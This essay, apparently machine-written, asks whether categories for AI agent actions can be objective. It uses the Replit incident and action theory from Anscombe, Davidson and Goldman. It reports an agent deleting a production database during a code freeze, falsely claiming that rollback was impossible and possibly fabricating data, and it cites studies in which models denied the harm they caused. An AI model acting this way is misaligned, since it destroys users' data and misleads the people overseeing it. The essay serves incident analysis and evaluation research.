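# Can categories for AI actions be objective? Natural kinds, conventions and how action taxonomies are revised

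## What action taxonomies are and what could make one objective

An action taxonomy is a list of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting what artificial intelligence (AI) agents do, such as planning a task, running a command, deceiving a user or exceeding their authority. Safety researchers and the people who keep incident databases both sort agent behaviour this way. Philosophers have long asked whether the classifications of chemistry, biology and psychiatry follow divisions that exist in the world or ones that people draw for their own purposes. The same question applies to the actions of AI agents, and the answer affects how anyone could show that a category is wrong and who has the standing to change it.

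### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, an online platform whose coding agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live, or production, database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier saved state. This was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically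 separate development databases from production ones.

Accounts differ on whether the agent fabricated data to hide the deletion. It generated about 4,000 records of fictional people. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes fabricated data as a cover for the deletion. The Register lists the fictional people among the agent's other errors and reports that Lemkin was complaining of fake data before the database disappeared. Whether "concealment" is a fair label depends partly on whether the agent fabricated the data before or after the deletion.

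People could describe the deletion as the execution of a command, an error, a breach of instructions or sabotage. Sabotage would require an aim to do damage, and Lemkin's post that Replit "goes rogue", reproduced in The Stack, comes closest to that description. Published classifications vary as widely. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* refers to "unauthorized destructive commands", while a machine classifier on the same page chose "lack of capability or robustness" and marked the incident as unintentional. The OECD entry gives the cause as malfunction and misuse. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, treat it as a leading case of an agent's mistake. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, file it under "insufficient control", their category for cases where users cannot easily pause, redirect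 or constrain an agent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) classes it as a first-party operational loss, which falls on the organisation using the agent. These classifiers all accept that the deletion happened, but they sort it by different features: what the agent did, what it should have done, what the user lacked, or who bears the loss.

### Agents, traces and taxonomies

Definitions of an AI agent vary, and the choice of definition determines which events a taxonomy has to cover. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Texas A&M University, defines an agent as software in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on what they return. The other Wang team, at Carnegie Mellon University, defines an agent more broadly as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward goals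 that a user has set. The 695 incidents in its study therefore include chatbots that posed as therapists and a smart speaker that played music at two in the morning.

A trace is the stored record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results during a task. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) uses public reports to rebuild a trace of the Replit deletion in four fragments: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, a tool call with a command to drop the production database, and the resulting change of state. The reasoning fragment is opaque because the public record does not contain it. A reader can therefore check that the agent issued a destructive command and that its instructions forbade changes, but not whether the agent misread its situation or meant harm. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence. In the Texas A&M team's experiments,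 Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final messages in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Even the command has to be partly reconstructed. In the Texas A&M version, the agent runs an ordinary test suite whose setup recreates a table in the production database, so the agent deletes nothing on purpose.

Deleting production data is a type of action, and each particular deletion is a token of that type. A taxonomy lists types, and its codebook contains the written definitions and decision rules that coders follow to assign tokens to types. Act-ONOMY, for example, is a taxonomy of agent actions. Other schemes sort incidents by root cause or by the way an interaction failed.

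Decision rules matter most where definitions overlap. The codebook of Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M defines "wrong target" as acting on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit, and "instruction disregard" as violating an explicit constraint such as a code freeze. The Replit deletion can satisfy both definitions, in which case coders must choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. That rule is reasonable, though a codebook written for lawyers might well give priority to the violated constraint.

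### What depends on the label

The same incidents can produce different statistics depending on how they are labelled. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures and records for each whether the agent acted, whether it was the target of an attack, or whether a person acted on its output. The agent acted in 380 records, and 33% of those involved real harm to someone, as opposed to a demonstration that harm was possible. But the curators marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, and depending on how those are reassigned, the share involving real harm ranges from 27% to 42%. Sometimes the agent turns out not to have been responsible at all. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

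Comparisons between systems depend on categories too. The Texas A&M team rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five current models through them. In the incidents labelled "instruction disregard", GPT-5.6-sol caused no harm and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 23% of sessions. In those labelled "unchecked authority", where an agent takes a high-impact step that a human process would have checked, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 43% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 29%. The groups are small, with eight and nineteen rebuilt incidents respectively and three runs of each per model, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, a buyer who looked at only one category would choose a different model depending on which one it was. Coders may also use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits, so broadening the definition of another category can move incidents out of it.

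How an action is classified also affects which permissions people give the agent. Someone who sees the Replit deletion as disobedience will want firmer instructions, while someone who sees a wrong target will want to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach. Wang and colleagues tested both sorts of remedy. On incidents that the models had repeatedly failed, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions without any remedy, and in 67% to 80% when the user's message restated the rule. In a separate set of runs, a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, and none of the five models caused harm. However, this left work unfinished, and GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in only 7 of 27 such sessions. Masad's separation of the databases is a remedy of the second sort, since it does not rely on the agent's obedience.

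How an action is described also affects who is blamed for it. The insurance analysis treats the agent's ability to reach production data from a development workflow as decisive, which shifts attention from the agent to whoever arranged its access. Amazon similarly attributed an outage linked to its coding agent Kiro to misconfigured access controls. A press headline cited by the Texas A&M team puts that explanation beside reports of a tool "deciding" to delete and recreate an environment. The Carnegie Mellon team files the Kiro case under "overextension of delegated authority", a phrase that allows for fault by both the agent and the people who gave it access.

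### Four senses of "objective"

Calling a category objective may mean that it does not depend on what anyone thinks. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts atoms of uranium-238, which belong together whether or not anybody classifies them, with atoms of elements whose English names begin with the letter b. A natural kind is a category that reflects a division like the first, and not only the interests of its users. Khalidi points out that the word "natural" is misleading because it suggests that artefacts and social life contain no such kinds. Whether they do needs an argument, but a type of action performed by software could in principle be a natural kind.

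Objectivity can also mean that independent judges who read the same trace with the same codebook assign the same label. Researchers commonly measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Carnegie Mellon team reports values from 0.74 to 0.93 for its failure modes.

A more demanding sense of objectivity concerns prediction. A category is projectible if its observed members are a reliable guide to the unobserved ones, and some categories are projectible only for a narrow purpose. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall counts only "categorical bottlenecks" as natural kinds. Ludwig (2023) explains in *From naturalness to materiality* that these categories serve inquirers with very different aims. A type of agent failure would come close to being a bottleneck if engineers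 could use it to predict which repair works and insurers could use it to predict losses.

Finally, a category may deserve respect because people reached it by a fair procedure. Brigandt argues in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* that the values behind a classification may have to include those of the people it affects, such as patients who receive a psychiatric diagnosis. For agent incidents, those people would include users like Lemkin and the executives whose records disappeared.

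A category can easily have some of these properties without the others. Whether a command has an even number of characters is a plain fact that coders will agree on, but it doesn't predict damage, and nobody with a stake in the matter helped choose the category. If users, developers and affected customers met on equal terms and adopted the category "reckless deletion", the procedure could be entirely fair while coders still disagreed about the Replit case. If a hidden flaw in one model's training produced a distinctive pattern of deletions, that pattern would be a real division and a good basis for predicting the model's behaviour, even if coders who saw only the traces put its instances under half a dozen different labels.

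Measured results show a milder version of the same separation. When a language model relabelled 72 of the Texas A&M team's incidents without seeing the original labels, it matched the root cause in 55 of them, a kappa of 0.70. Differences between root causes explained only 18% of the variation in how often the rebuilt incidents ended in harm, while differences between individual incidents explained 75%. Coders can therefore repeat these labels fairly well, but the labels are only a modest guide to harm. They might better predict something else, such as which defence works.

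### The main positions

Essentialism is the most demanding form of realism about kinds. It holds that every natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members must have. The standard example is the molecular structure of water. An essentialist about agent actions would have to find a property that every deception has and nothing else does. Most philosophers of science have given up this requirement, since even the members of a biological species vary too much to share an essence.

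Causal accounts require only that members of a kind share a cluster of properties and that causes explain why those properties occur together. The leading versions are Richard Boyd's property-cluster theory and Khalidi's account of kinds as nodes in causal networks. If they are right, experiments can provide evidence about how to classify actions. In the Texas A&M team's Replit reconstruction, models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions when tests used the production database, and in none of 15 when tests used a temporary one. Running tests on the production database was therefore a cause of the harm in the reconstruction. Showing that this harm belongs to a kind would also require evidence that other events with the same cause resemble it in further ways.

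Pluralist realism, which John Dupré has defended, holds that the world has many real divisions, which cut across one another. On this view, "breach of instructions" and "wrong target" could both be real categories. An investigator would choose which to use based on their interests, but those interests wouldn't create either category.

Conventionalists draw a different lesson from the same variety. In Khalidi's illustration of their position, American and British butchers cut up a cow differently, and it would be foolish of either to call their own cuts the true ones. Scientific categories may likewise reflect the needs of a culture or a period, and later researchers have rejected many classifications that were once held with confidence. Khalidi replies that if scientific categories matched nothing in the world, their success in prediction and explanation would be a fluke. He adds that a classification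 can serve an interest and still be accurate, because people are interested, among other things, in finding out what groupings exist. This reply is strong for a taxonomy meant to explain, but weaker for a list written to settle insurance claims.

Ludwig and Brigandt would drop talk of natural kinds. Ludwig argues that once researchers know whether a category picks out a stable cluster of properties, and whether it serves many purposes or one, asking if it is *really* a natural kind only adds a boundary dispute. Brigandt objects on more political grounds that the term hides the human aims behind a classification and makes it look immutable, when people are responsible for it and could change it. Defenders of the term answer that it gives philosophers and scientists a shared starting point. Ludwig grants that this is a reason not to abolish the term without replacing it, and offers "material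 kinds" as a substitute meant to preserve the idea that the world limits how far people can reshape their categories.

Because of that limit, a negotiated category need not be arbitrary. A category is negotiated if people settled its boundary by discussion or bargaining and could have settled it differently. It is arbitrary if its members have nothing in common beyond the feature that defines it. For example, the law decides who counts as married, yet in many societies married and unmarried men also differ in life expectancy.

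The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy is negotiated in this sense. Wang and colleagues went through more than sixteen rounds of discussion and recoding before settling on twelve failure modes. They separated "no timely intervention", where users had no real chance to stop the agent, from "intervention or handoff failure", where users tried to stop it and it carried on, because what users could have done differed between the two. They also drew 280 records that their search had passed over, found 23 relevant incidents, and placed them all in existing categories. This is a fairly weak test, since the researchers judged the fit of their own scheme and could assign several modes to a single incident, but incidents that fitted no category would have counted against the scheme.

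## How one event falls under many action descriptions

Before coders can classify an agent's action, they have to decide where it starts and stops and which description of it to use. Philosophers have argued about both problems since the 1950s, using examples such as pumping water and flipping a switch.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. She counts this as one action with four descriptions. Because his fingers are round the pump handle, moving his arm is operating the pump, and because the water is poisoned, it is also poisoning the household.

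The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so we have to specify the description before we can say whether the act was intentional. If the man's energetic pumping scares a squirrel, he scares it unintentionally, although this is the same act as his intentional pumping. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his own father unintentionally.

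In Donald Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson, too, held that this was one action with four descriptions. As Pfeifer (1989) explains in *Actions and Other Events*, Davidson's test was that two events are identical if they have exactly the same causes and effects.

Alvin Goldman disagreed. For Goldman, an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and two acts are the same only if the person, the property and the time all match. Operating a pump and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man performs at least four acts. Goldman said that one act "generates" another, and he distinguished four ways in which this happens:

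- An act can generate another through its effects, as flipping a switch generates turning on the light.
- A rule can make the connection. Extending an arm from a car window counts as signalling a turn.
- Circumstances can do so too. If George has just jumped six feet, then jumping three inches higher is outjumping George.
- Adding detail also yields a further act, since running a mile at eight miles an hour is a different act from running a mile.

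Each view has awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that on Goldman's view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three pumpings. On Davidson's view, if Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight, the shooting is the killing, so Donald finished killing Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died. Anscombe replies to such puzzles that a true sentence can sound odd. For example, it can be true that a man married his widow, though she was not a widow when he married her.

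Joel Feinberg observed that people can expand the description of an act to include its effects, or narrow it to a bodily movement, and called this the accordion effect. If flipping the switch alerted the burglar, then the person who flipped it alerted the burglar. Both sides can accept this, but Davidson takes the expanded description to describe the same act, while Goldman takes it to describe a different one.

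For statistics, the gap between Davidson and Goldman is smaller than it looks. Goldman drew acts that generate one another as a connected tree, so someone who accepts his theory could count trees. Pfeifer extends the shooting example by having Donald whistle "Dixie" while he shoots Alvin. The whistling forms a separate tree, and Davidson would also count it as a separate event. The danger is counting descriptions without noticing. Pfeifer quotes a legal case from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, in which a woman who shot her boyfriend received seven years for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how these could be two distinct crimes if they were not two distinct actions. A court may have good reasons to punish one act under two headings, but a researcher who added up the convictions would overstate how many things the woman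 did.

### Six descriptions of the Replit deletion

Anscombe's phrase "in these circumstances" suggests a way to lay out the Replit case. Each description in the table is true, but its truth depends on some fact beyond the command the agent issued.

| What the agent did | What makes the description true |
|---|---|
| Issued a command to a database | The command itself |
| Deleted records | The database carried out the command |
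| Deleted a company's live data | The agent was connected to the production database and not to a test copy |
| Broke a code and action freeze | Lemkin had ordered that there be no more changes without explicit permission |
| Left Lemkin without the records of some 1,200 executives | Nobody had yet restored the data |
| Led Replit to separate its development and production databases | The company's staff responded to the deletion |

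Davidson would count one act here and Goldman six. The breach of the freeze falls under Goldman's second kind of generation because it depends on a rule. If Lemkin had lifted the freeze an hour earlier, the same command would have caused the same loss without breaching anything.

The last two descriptions illustrate the accordion effect and show that a description can be true only for a time. The OECD entry's AI-generated explanation refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who classified the event by its effect on the first day, when the agent insisted that recovery was impossible, would have chosen a more serious category than someone who waited for the rollback. The final description extends the act to include consequences that depended on other people's decisions, and few classifiers would want to go that far. Feinberg's observation provides no rule about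 where to stop, so the codebook needs to include one.

The table omits "sabotaged the company" because that description requires an aim that nobody has established. If the real deletion was a side effect of running tests, as in the Texas A&M team's reconstruction, the agent intentionally "ran the tests", and "deleted the live data" describes an unintended effect, like scaring the squirrel.

### How many violations?

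Suppose an auditor wants to know how many violations the agent committed between 18 and 20 July 2025. According to The Register, Lemkin complained on 18 July about fake data and fake reports. The deletion and the false statement about the rollback followed. On 20 July the agent broke a code freeze again, seconds after Lemkin posted that such freezes were unenforceable.

If the unit is the whole incident, there can be just one violation. The AI Incident Database covers the deletion, the fabricated test results and data, and the false claim about the rollback in a single entry. If the unit is a turn, meaning everything the agent does between two messages from the user, there were at least three violations: the deletion, the false claim and the second breach of a freeze. The fabricated data would add more.

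If each tool call counts as one action, the number of violations is unclear from the public record. The agent later wrote that it had run "database commands", but a published reconstruction of the trace contains only one. The same loss would count as twelve violations if the agent deleted twelve tables one at a time, but as one if it dropped the whole database with a single command. The false claim about the rollback would not be counted at all if the agent made it in a message without calling a tool.

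Each unit suits a different purpose. Counting tool calls makes sense for an engineer designing a filter to block dangerous commands, while counting turns shows how often a user had a chance to step in. A company deciding whether to buy the agent may care most about the share of tasks that go wrong. Problems arise when someone compares a rate per call from one study with a rate per task from another.

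Logging software complicates the choice, because it divides a trace into spans, each recording one unit of activity such as a call to the language model or to a tool. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks (2026) note that the structure of the spans depends on how developers set up the logging as well as on what the agent does. They examined TRAIL, a benchmark in which human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, using more than twenty categories. In one trace, the model repeatedly sent malformed arguments to a tool that scrolls down a page. For two steps the annotators attached the error to the tool's span, where the call failed. For the next two they attached it to the model's span, where the bad arguments originated. The mistake was the same each time, so the number of "tool errors" in that trace depends on which span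 the annotators chose.

Smaller units do not always give a more accurate description. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. When they checked individual spans, they caught the malformed arguments and the invented answer but missed the poor searching and wasted effort. When they assessed the run as a whole, they caught the poor searching and wasted effort but missed the malformed arguments.

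Another decision is how to combine judgments of small units into a judgment of a larger one. By default, the Deepchecks system marks a whole trace as failed if any span in it fails. TRAIL's annotators gave 44 traces an overall score of at least 3.5 out of 5 even though those traces had span-level errors. In one trace with a perfect overall score, the only error was a missing formatting tag in one of eleven spans. The default rule counts that trace as a failure, just as it does a trace in which the agent invents its answer. The Deepchecks system also allows other rules, such as failing a trace only when the proportion of failed spans passes a threshold, and each rule would produce a different failure rate from the same annotations.

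### Act or effect

A taxonomy can group events by what the agent did or by what happened as a result. Speech-act theory, which J. L. Austin founded, clearly separates the two. It distinguishes the words a speaker utters (the locution), what the speaker does in uttering them (the illocution) and what the speaker brings about by uttering them (the perlocution). Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, use the example "Can you pass the salt?" The locution is those words in that order, the illocution is a request, and one perlocutionary effect is that somebody passes the salt.

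Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research apply the distinction to language models because researchers use the word "harm" both for what a system does and for the consequences. They propose that harms are always perlocutionary effects, and they build their taxonomy from the acts that cause these harms. They also separate effects that occur as soon as a system produces its output from later ones.

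The Replit agent's statement about the rollback fits this scheme. In saying that recovery was impossible, the agent made a false assertion. By saying it, the agent delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database. If Lemkin had ignored the statement and tried the rollback at once, the assertion would still have been false, but it would not have delayed the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

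The same analysis applies to the deletion only by analogy, since a database is not a listener. The agent issued a command to delete the data, and the data disappeared. If the command had failed for lack of permission, a taxonomy of acts would still put the attempt in the same category as the actual deletion, while a taxonomy of effects would put it under a minor heading or leave it out. The OECD's harm types for the Replit case, "economic/property" and "reputational", are categories of effect and could equally apply to a data centre fire.

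Whether to classify by effect or by behaviour depends on what the classifier wants to change. Categories of effect are useful for compensation and for deciding which incidents deserve attention first. They are less useful for working out how to change an agent's behaviour, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. After Replit separated its databases, for example, an agent could issue the same command as before and destroy only test data. Some categories fall between the two. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon classify what happened between the agent and the people around it, and argue that errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable units.

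One drawback of classifying acts rather than effects is that a classifier needs some view of what the agent was trying to do. Corvi and colleagues describe illocution as concerned with purpose, and the same false sentence can be a lie, a guess or a mistake depending on the agent's purpose.

### Evidence of an agent's intention

Whether AI agents have intentions is disputed. On Davidson's account, a movement is an action only if it is intentional under some description, so if software has no intentions, the deletion was not the agent's action. The accordion effect would then apply only to people's acts, such as Lemkin's decision to use the agent or Replit's decision to give it access. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker notion of acting, in which ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act but a fire does not. A taxonomy can use this notion for "deleted a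 file", but will have difficulty using it for "sabotaged".

The most obvious evidence is what the agent says about itself. Anscombe repeatedly asked "Why?" to show how a person's intentions are ordered: he moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the water supply. Lemkin questioned the Replit agent too, but Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he began by asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent accepted the description already in the question, admitted to a catastrophic error of judgement, and rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. A language model can produce such a confession by agreeing with the user, regardless of what caused the deletion.

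Intentions may also be visible in behaviour. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that Anscombe wanted to combat the idea that we discover a man's intentions only by enquiring into the contents of his mind. She also proposed that someone who does one thing in order to achieve another must treat being told that it won't work as incompatible with having that intention. Testers could adapt this condition to the Replit agent, which said that it had panicked in response to empty queries. They could recreate the situation and tell the agent beforehand that deleting the tables would not fix the queries. If it originally deleted them to fix the queries, this warning should make it stop. Testers would also need runs with an irrelevant warning, since any warning might make the model cautious enough to stop.

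A suitable motive in an agent's trace is not enough to show that it acted intentionally. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire caused the man to fall, yet he did not drop him intentionally. Some philosophers respond that an intentional movement must be sensitive to circumstances, so a climber who was dropping the man intentionally would adjust his hands if the rope were sticky. Similarly, if a coding agent's first attempt at deletion failed, searching for other credentials would be evidence that it was aiming at the deletion, whereas carrying on with its tests would suggest that it was not.

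People who classify incidents from news reports lack most of this evidence, because they cannot rerun the agent and rarely see its reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore based each failure mode on observable evidence in the source reports rather than on inferred intentions or mental states. Their category "insufficient control", for example, depends on what the user could do, and that information may well be in a report.

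This restriction is sensible for their sources, but it loses information that matters for prevention. An agent that misunderstood the limits of its task and one that understood and ignored them can both commit a "boundary violation", but they need different repairs. A field for intent may not recover this difference. In the AI Incident Database, that field records whether the risk "is presented as" an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the Replit entry's "unintentional" label is a machine's classification of how other people portrayed the event.

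### Two labels for one step

Even with a fixed unit and no guesses about intention, one step can fall into two categories. In one TRAIL trace, a model was supposed to use a search tool but answered from its existing knowledge. The annotators labelled that span both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". TRAIL defines the first as deviating from the task or subtask, and the second as failing to perform the task and doing something else. The categories are in different branches of the taxonomy, so the same omission counts as a planning error and as a reasoning error. The annotators rated its impact high under the first label and medium under the second.

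Madvil and colleagues conclude that the two definitions describe the same failure and that annotators could reasonably choose either. They had an interest in finding fault with the TRAIL benchmark, because they were comparing its labels with their own product's output, but the definitions clearly overlap. The annotators' notes differ slightly. In one, the annotator wrote that the model departed from its planned steps and fabricated its output, and in the other, that it did not search as instructed. An agent can abandon its own plan while obeying its instructions, so tighter definitions might separate the categories in other cases, but here the plan and the instruction required the same search. Davidson would say that the model did one thing wrong, while Goldman would say that it did two, which is also how a chart of errors by category counts them.

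### Which description explains?

A conventionalist could take the double label as typical and argue that if every event has many true descriptions, the facts cannot determine which one to use, so the classifier's purposes must. Realists accept that there are many true descriptions but deny that they are all equally explanatory. An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain Davidson's theory supports them. A man called Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but if Larry went for the haircut, only that desire explains why he went. On Davidson's theory, it explains the trip because it caused him to go.

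Descriptions of the Replit deletion differ in the same way. "Led Replit to separate its databases" is true but doesn't explain why the data disappeared. "Caused a loss of data" doesn't explain it either, because it describes the action by its effect and would be true of any deletion, whatever its cause. "Ran tests against the production database" is more informative because it identifies something that made a difference in the Texas A&M reconstruction, where the deletions stopped when the tests used a temporary database.

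What counts as an explanation depends on the question, as the conventionalist can point out, but once somebody has asked a particular question, their preferences don't determine the answer. An engineer asks why the data disappeared, while a manager may ask why the freeze did not hold, and the best description for one may be useless to the other. Developers could test whether errors under two TRAIL labels have different causes by rerunning tasks in which agents skip a required search, restating the instruction in some runs and reminding the agent of its own plan in others. If both changes reduced the errors under both labels by the same amount, there would be little reason to keep two categories. If each change mainly reduced errors under a different label, the labels would correspond to different causes, even though a single step can receive both.

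## Resemblance, causes and the case for natural kinds of action

The simplest way to sort actions is to put similar ones together. Two deletions of customer records go under one heading and a refusal to run a command goes under another, and this requires no theory of causes. But in 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that the number of properties two actions share does not measure their similarity if every possible property counts.

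### The ugly duckling theorem

According to Watanabe's theorem, if every subset of a collection of n different objects counts as a property of its members, then every pair of those objects shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

In the proof, each property is a subset of the n objects. Each object is either in or out of a subset, so there are 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one. Two objects share a property when both are in the subset. The other n − 2 objects can each be in or out, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, whatever they are like. By the same reasoning, each of the two has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, on this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

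Suppose a coding agent did four things:

- A: It renamed a file, as the user had asked.
- B: It permanently deleted some old logs, as the user had asked.
- C: It renamed a file that the user had told it to leave alone.
- D: It permanently deleted a customer table that the user had told it to leave alone.

With four actions there are 16 properties, of which each action has eight and each pair shares four. A and B share the subsets {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. The subset {A, B} is the property of being authorised. A and D also share four subsets, {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}, although they seem to have much less in common. The subset {A, D} contains the actions that are either both reversible and authorised or neither, which can be called "matched". Blumson illustrates the problem in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* by dividing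 the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Here that is 4 out of 12, or one third, for every pair.

Blumson also derives the result without treating properties as sets, by combining descriptions with "and", "or" and "not" and counting equivalent descriptions once. If we describe actions only by whether they are reversible and whether they are authorised, there are four complete descriptions, such as "reversible and unauthorised", and 16 descriptions in all. There would still be only 16 for a million actions, and any two actions with different complete descriptions would share four of them.

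It is hard to find a rule that removes the unwanted properties from the list and keeps the rest, though many people will object that "matched" is not a real property and should not have been included. Blumson first considers a rule that admits only properties that something actually has. This doesn't change how many properties any two objects share, because no object has the properties it removes. A rule that admits only complete descriptions removes too much, since A, B, C and D then have one property each and no pair shares any.

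David Armstrong proposed a compromise. He accepted combinations with "and", as long as something satisfied them, but rejected negative properties and combinations with "or". John Bacon found a flaw in this. Suppose D has the properties "irreversible" and "unauthorised". Armstrong must then also accept "irreversible and unauthorised". But "irreversible" is logically equivalent to "irreversible, or irreversible and unauthorised", which combines two accepted properties with "or", so Armstrong's rules exclude "irreversible" itself. The same argument applies to any two properties, so nothing can have more than one. These failures make it unlikely that logic alone will identify the real properties, though Blumson does not claim that every possible rule fails this way.

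Quine (1969) argued that defining similarity by shared properties is circular. If shared properties can define similarity when shared sets cannot, this must be because only significantly similar things share a property. We would then have to understand similarity before we could decide what counts as a property.

### Goodman and the need for weights

Nelson Goodman made the same count in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He had earlier used an invented word, "grue", to show that past resemblance does not settle what to expect next. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about an emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, a model's perfect record in testing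 is consistent with both "obeys instructions" and "obeys instructions until release". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

The usual response is to give some properties more weight than others. Goodman thought that the weights reflect how important people take each property to be, while David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson leaves this question open and asks how logic might constrain the weights. He proposes that a more specific property should have at least as much weight as any broader property that follows from it. "Reversible and authorised" would then count for at least as much as "authorised", and "authorised" for at least as much as "authorised or reversible".

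This is sensible, but it doesn't determine the weights for the agent's four actions. "Reversible", "authorised" and "matched" each cover two of the four complete descriptions, and Blumson's conditions allow any of the three to have the greatest weight.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) derives weights for properties from the length of their descriptions rather than from anyone's purposes. Imafuku treats each property as a computer program that generates a set of objects. A program of length L has weight e^(−βL), where β controls how heavily length counts. If β is zero, all programs count equally and the ugly duckling problem returns. If β is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and two objects are similar if the shortest program whose set includes both is barely longer than the shortest program whose set includes one of them.

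However, a description's length depends on the language. In English, "reversible" is one word and "matched" needed a sentence of explanation. Speakers of a language whose basic words were "authorised" and "matched" would have to explain "reversible" as "both authorised and matched, or else neither", which picks out A and C. Imafuku measures length on one fixed universal computer, so the choice of computer can bring in a preference for some properties. This choice matters less for long descriptions, because one universal computer can imitate another by running an extra program of fixed length, but it could determine the result for labels as short as these.

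### How a purpose supplies the weights

People who sort actions usually want to predict something, which gives them a reason to weight one property above another. Suppose the agent's four actions had the following consequences, with repair time in hours of work. The figures are invented.

| Action | Reversible | Authorised | Repair cost | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
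| B | No | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| C | Yes | No | 1 | 10 |
| D | No | No | 9 | 10 |

A repair manager sorts the actions by reversibility and uses the average cost in each group as the prediction for its members. A and C both cost 1, and B and D both cost 9, so the predictions are perfect. The manager then uses the same two groups to predict complaints. Each group contains one action with no complaints and one with ten, so every prediction is 5 and is wrong by 5. The mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) is therefore 25.

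A customer-relations manager sorts the actions by authorisation instead and predicts complaints perfectly. But each group contains one action that cost 1 and one that cost 9. The predicted cost is always the group average of 5, which is wrong by 4 each time, so the mean squared error is 16.

Predicting the overall average for every action, without sorting the actions, would also give errors of 25 for complaints and 16 for cost. Each manager's categories therefore predict one outcome perfectly and don't help predict the other. This supports the conventionalist, since neither sorting is better until someone has chosen an outcome to predict.

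The same figures also support the realist. Sorting the actions into matched and unmatched would give errors of 16 for cost and 25 for complaints, so these categories are useless for predicting either. The managers' interests determine which outcome matters to them but not which properties predict it, so authorisation would not predict costs even if the repair manager wanted it to.

A taxonomist could record both properties and serve both managers. But the number of categories doubles with each yes-or-no property, so ten properties produce 1,024 categories, most of which would contain few incidents or none. The example is also unusually simple, because each outcome depends on one property and the two properties are independent. If irreversible actions were usually unauthorised as well, either property would help to predict both outcomes. Realists think that many properties often occur together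 in this way, which makes some categories better than others. They also think that a good theory of kinds should explain why those properties occur together.

### Essences

An essence would explain well why a kind's properties occur together. Chemists who find that a metal has several of gold's familiar properties can infer that its atoms have 79 protons, and then expect the rest of gold's properties. The number of protons determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, and these largely determine how it reacts. The atom also keeps its protons when someone moves it to another laboratory. According to Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2014), the main scientific attraction of essences is that the properties by which people recognise a kind occur together because they have a common cause.

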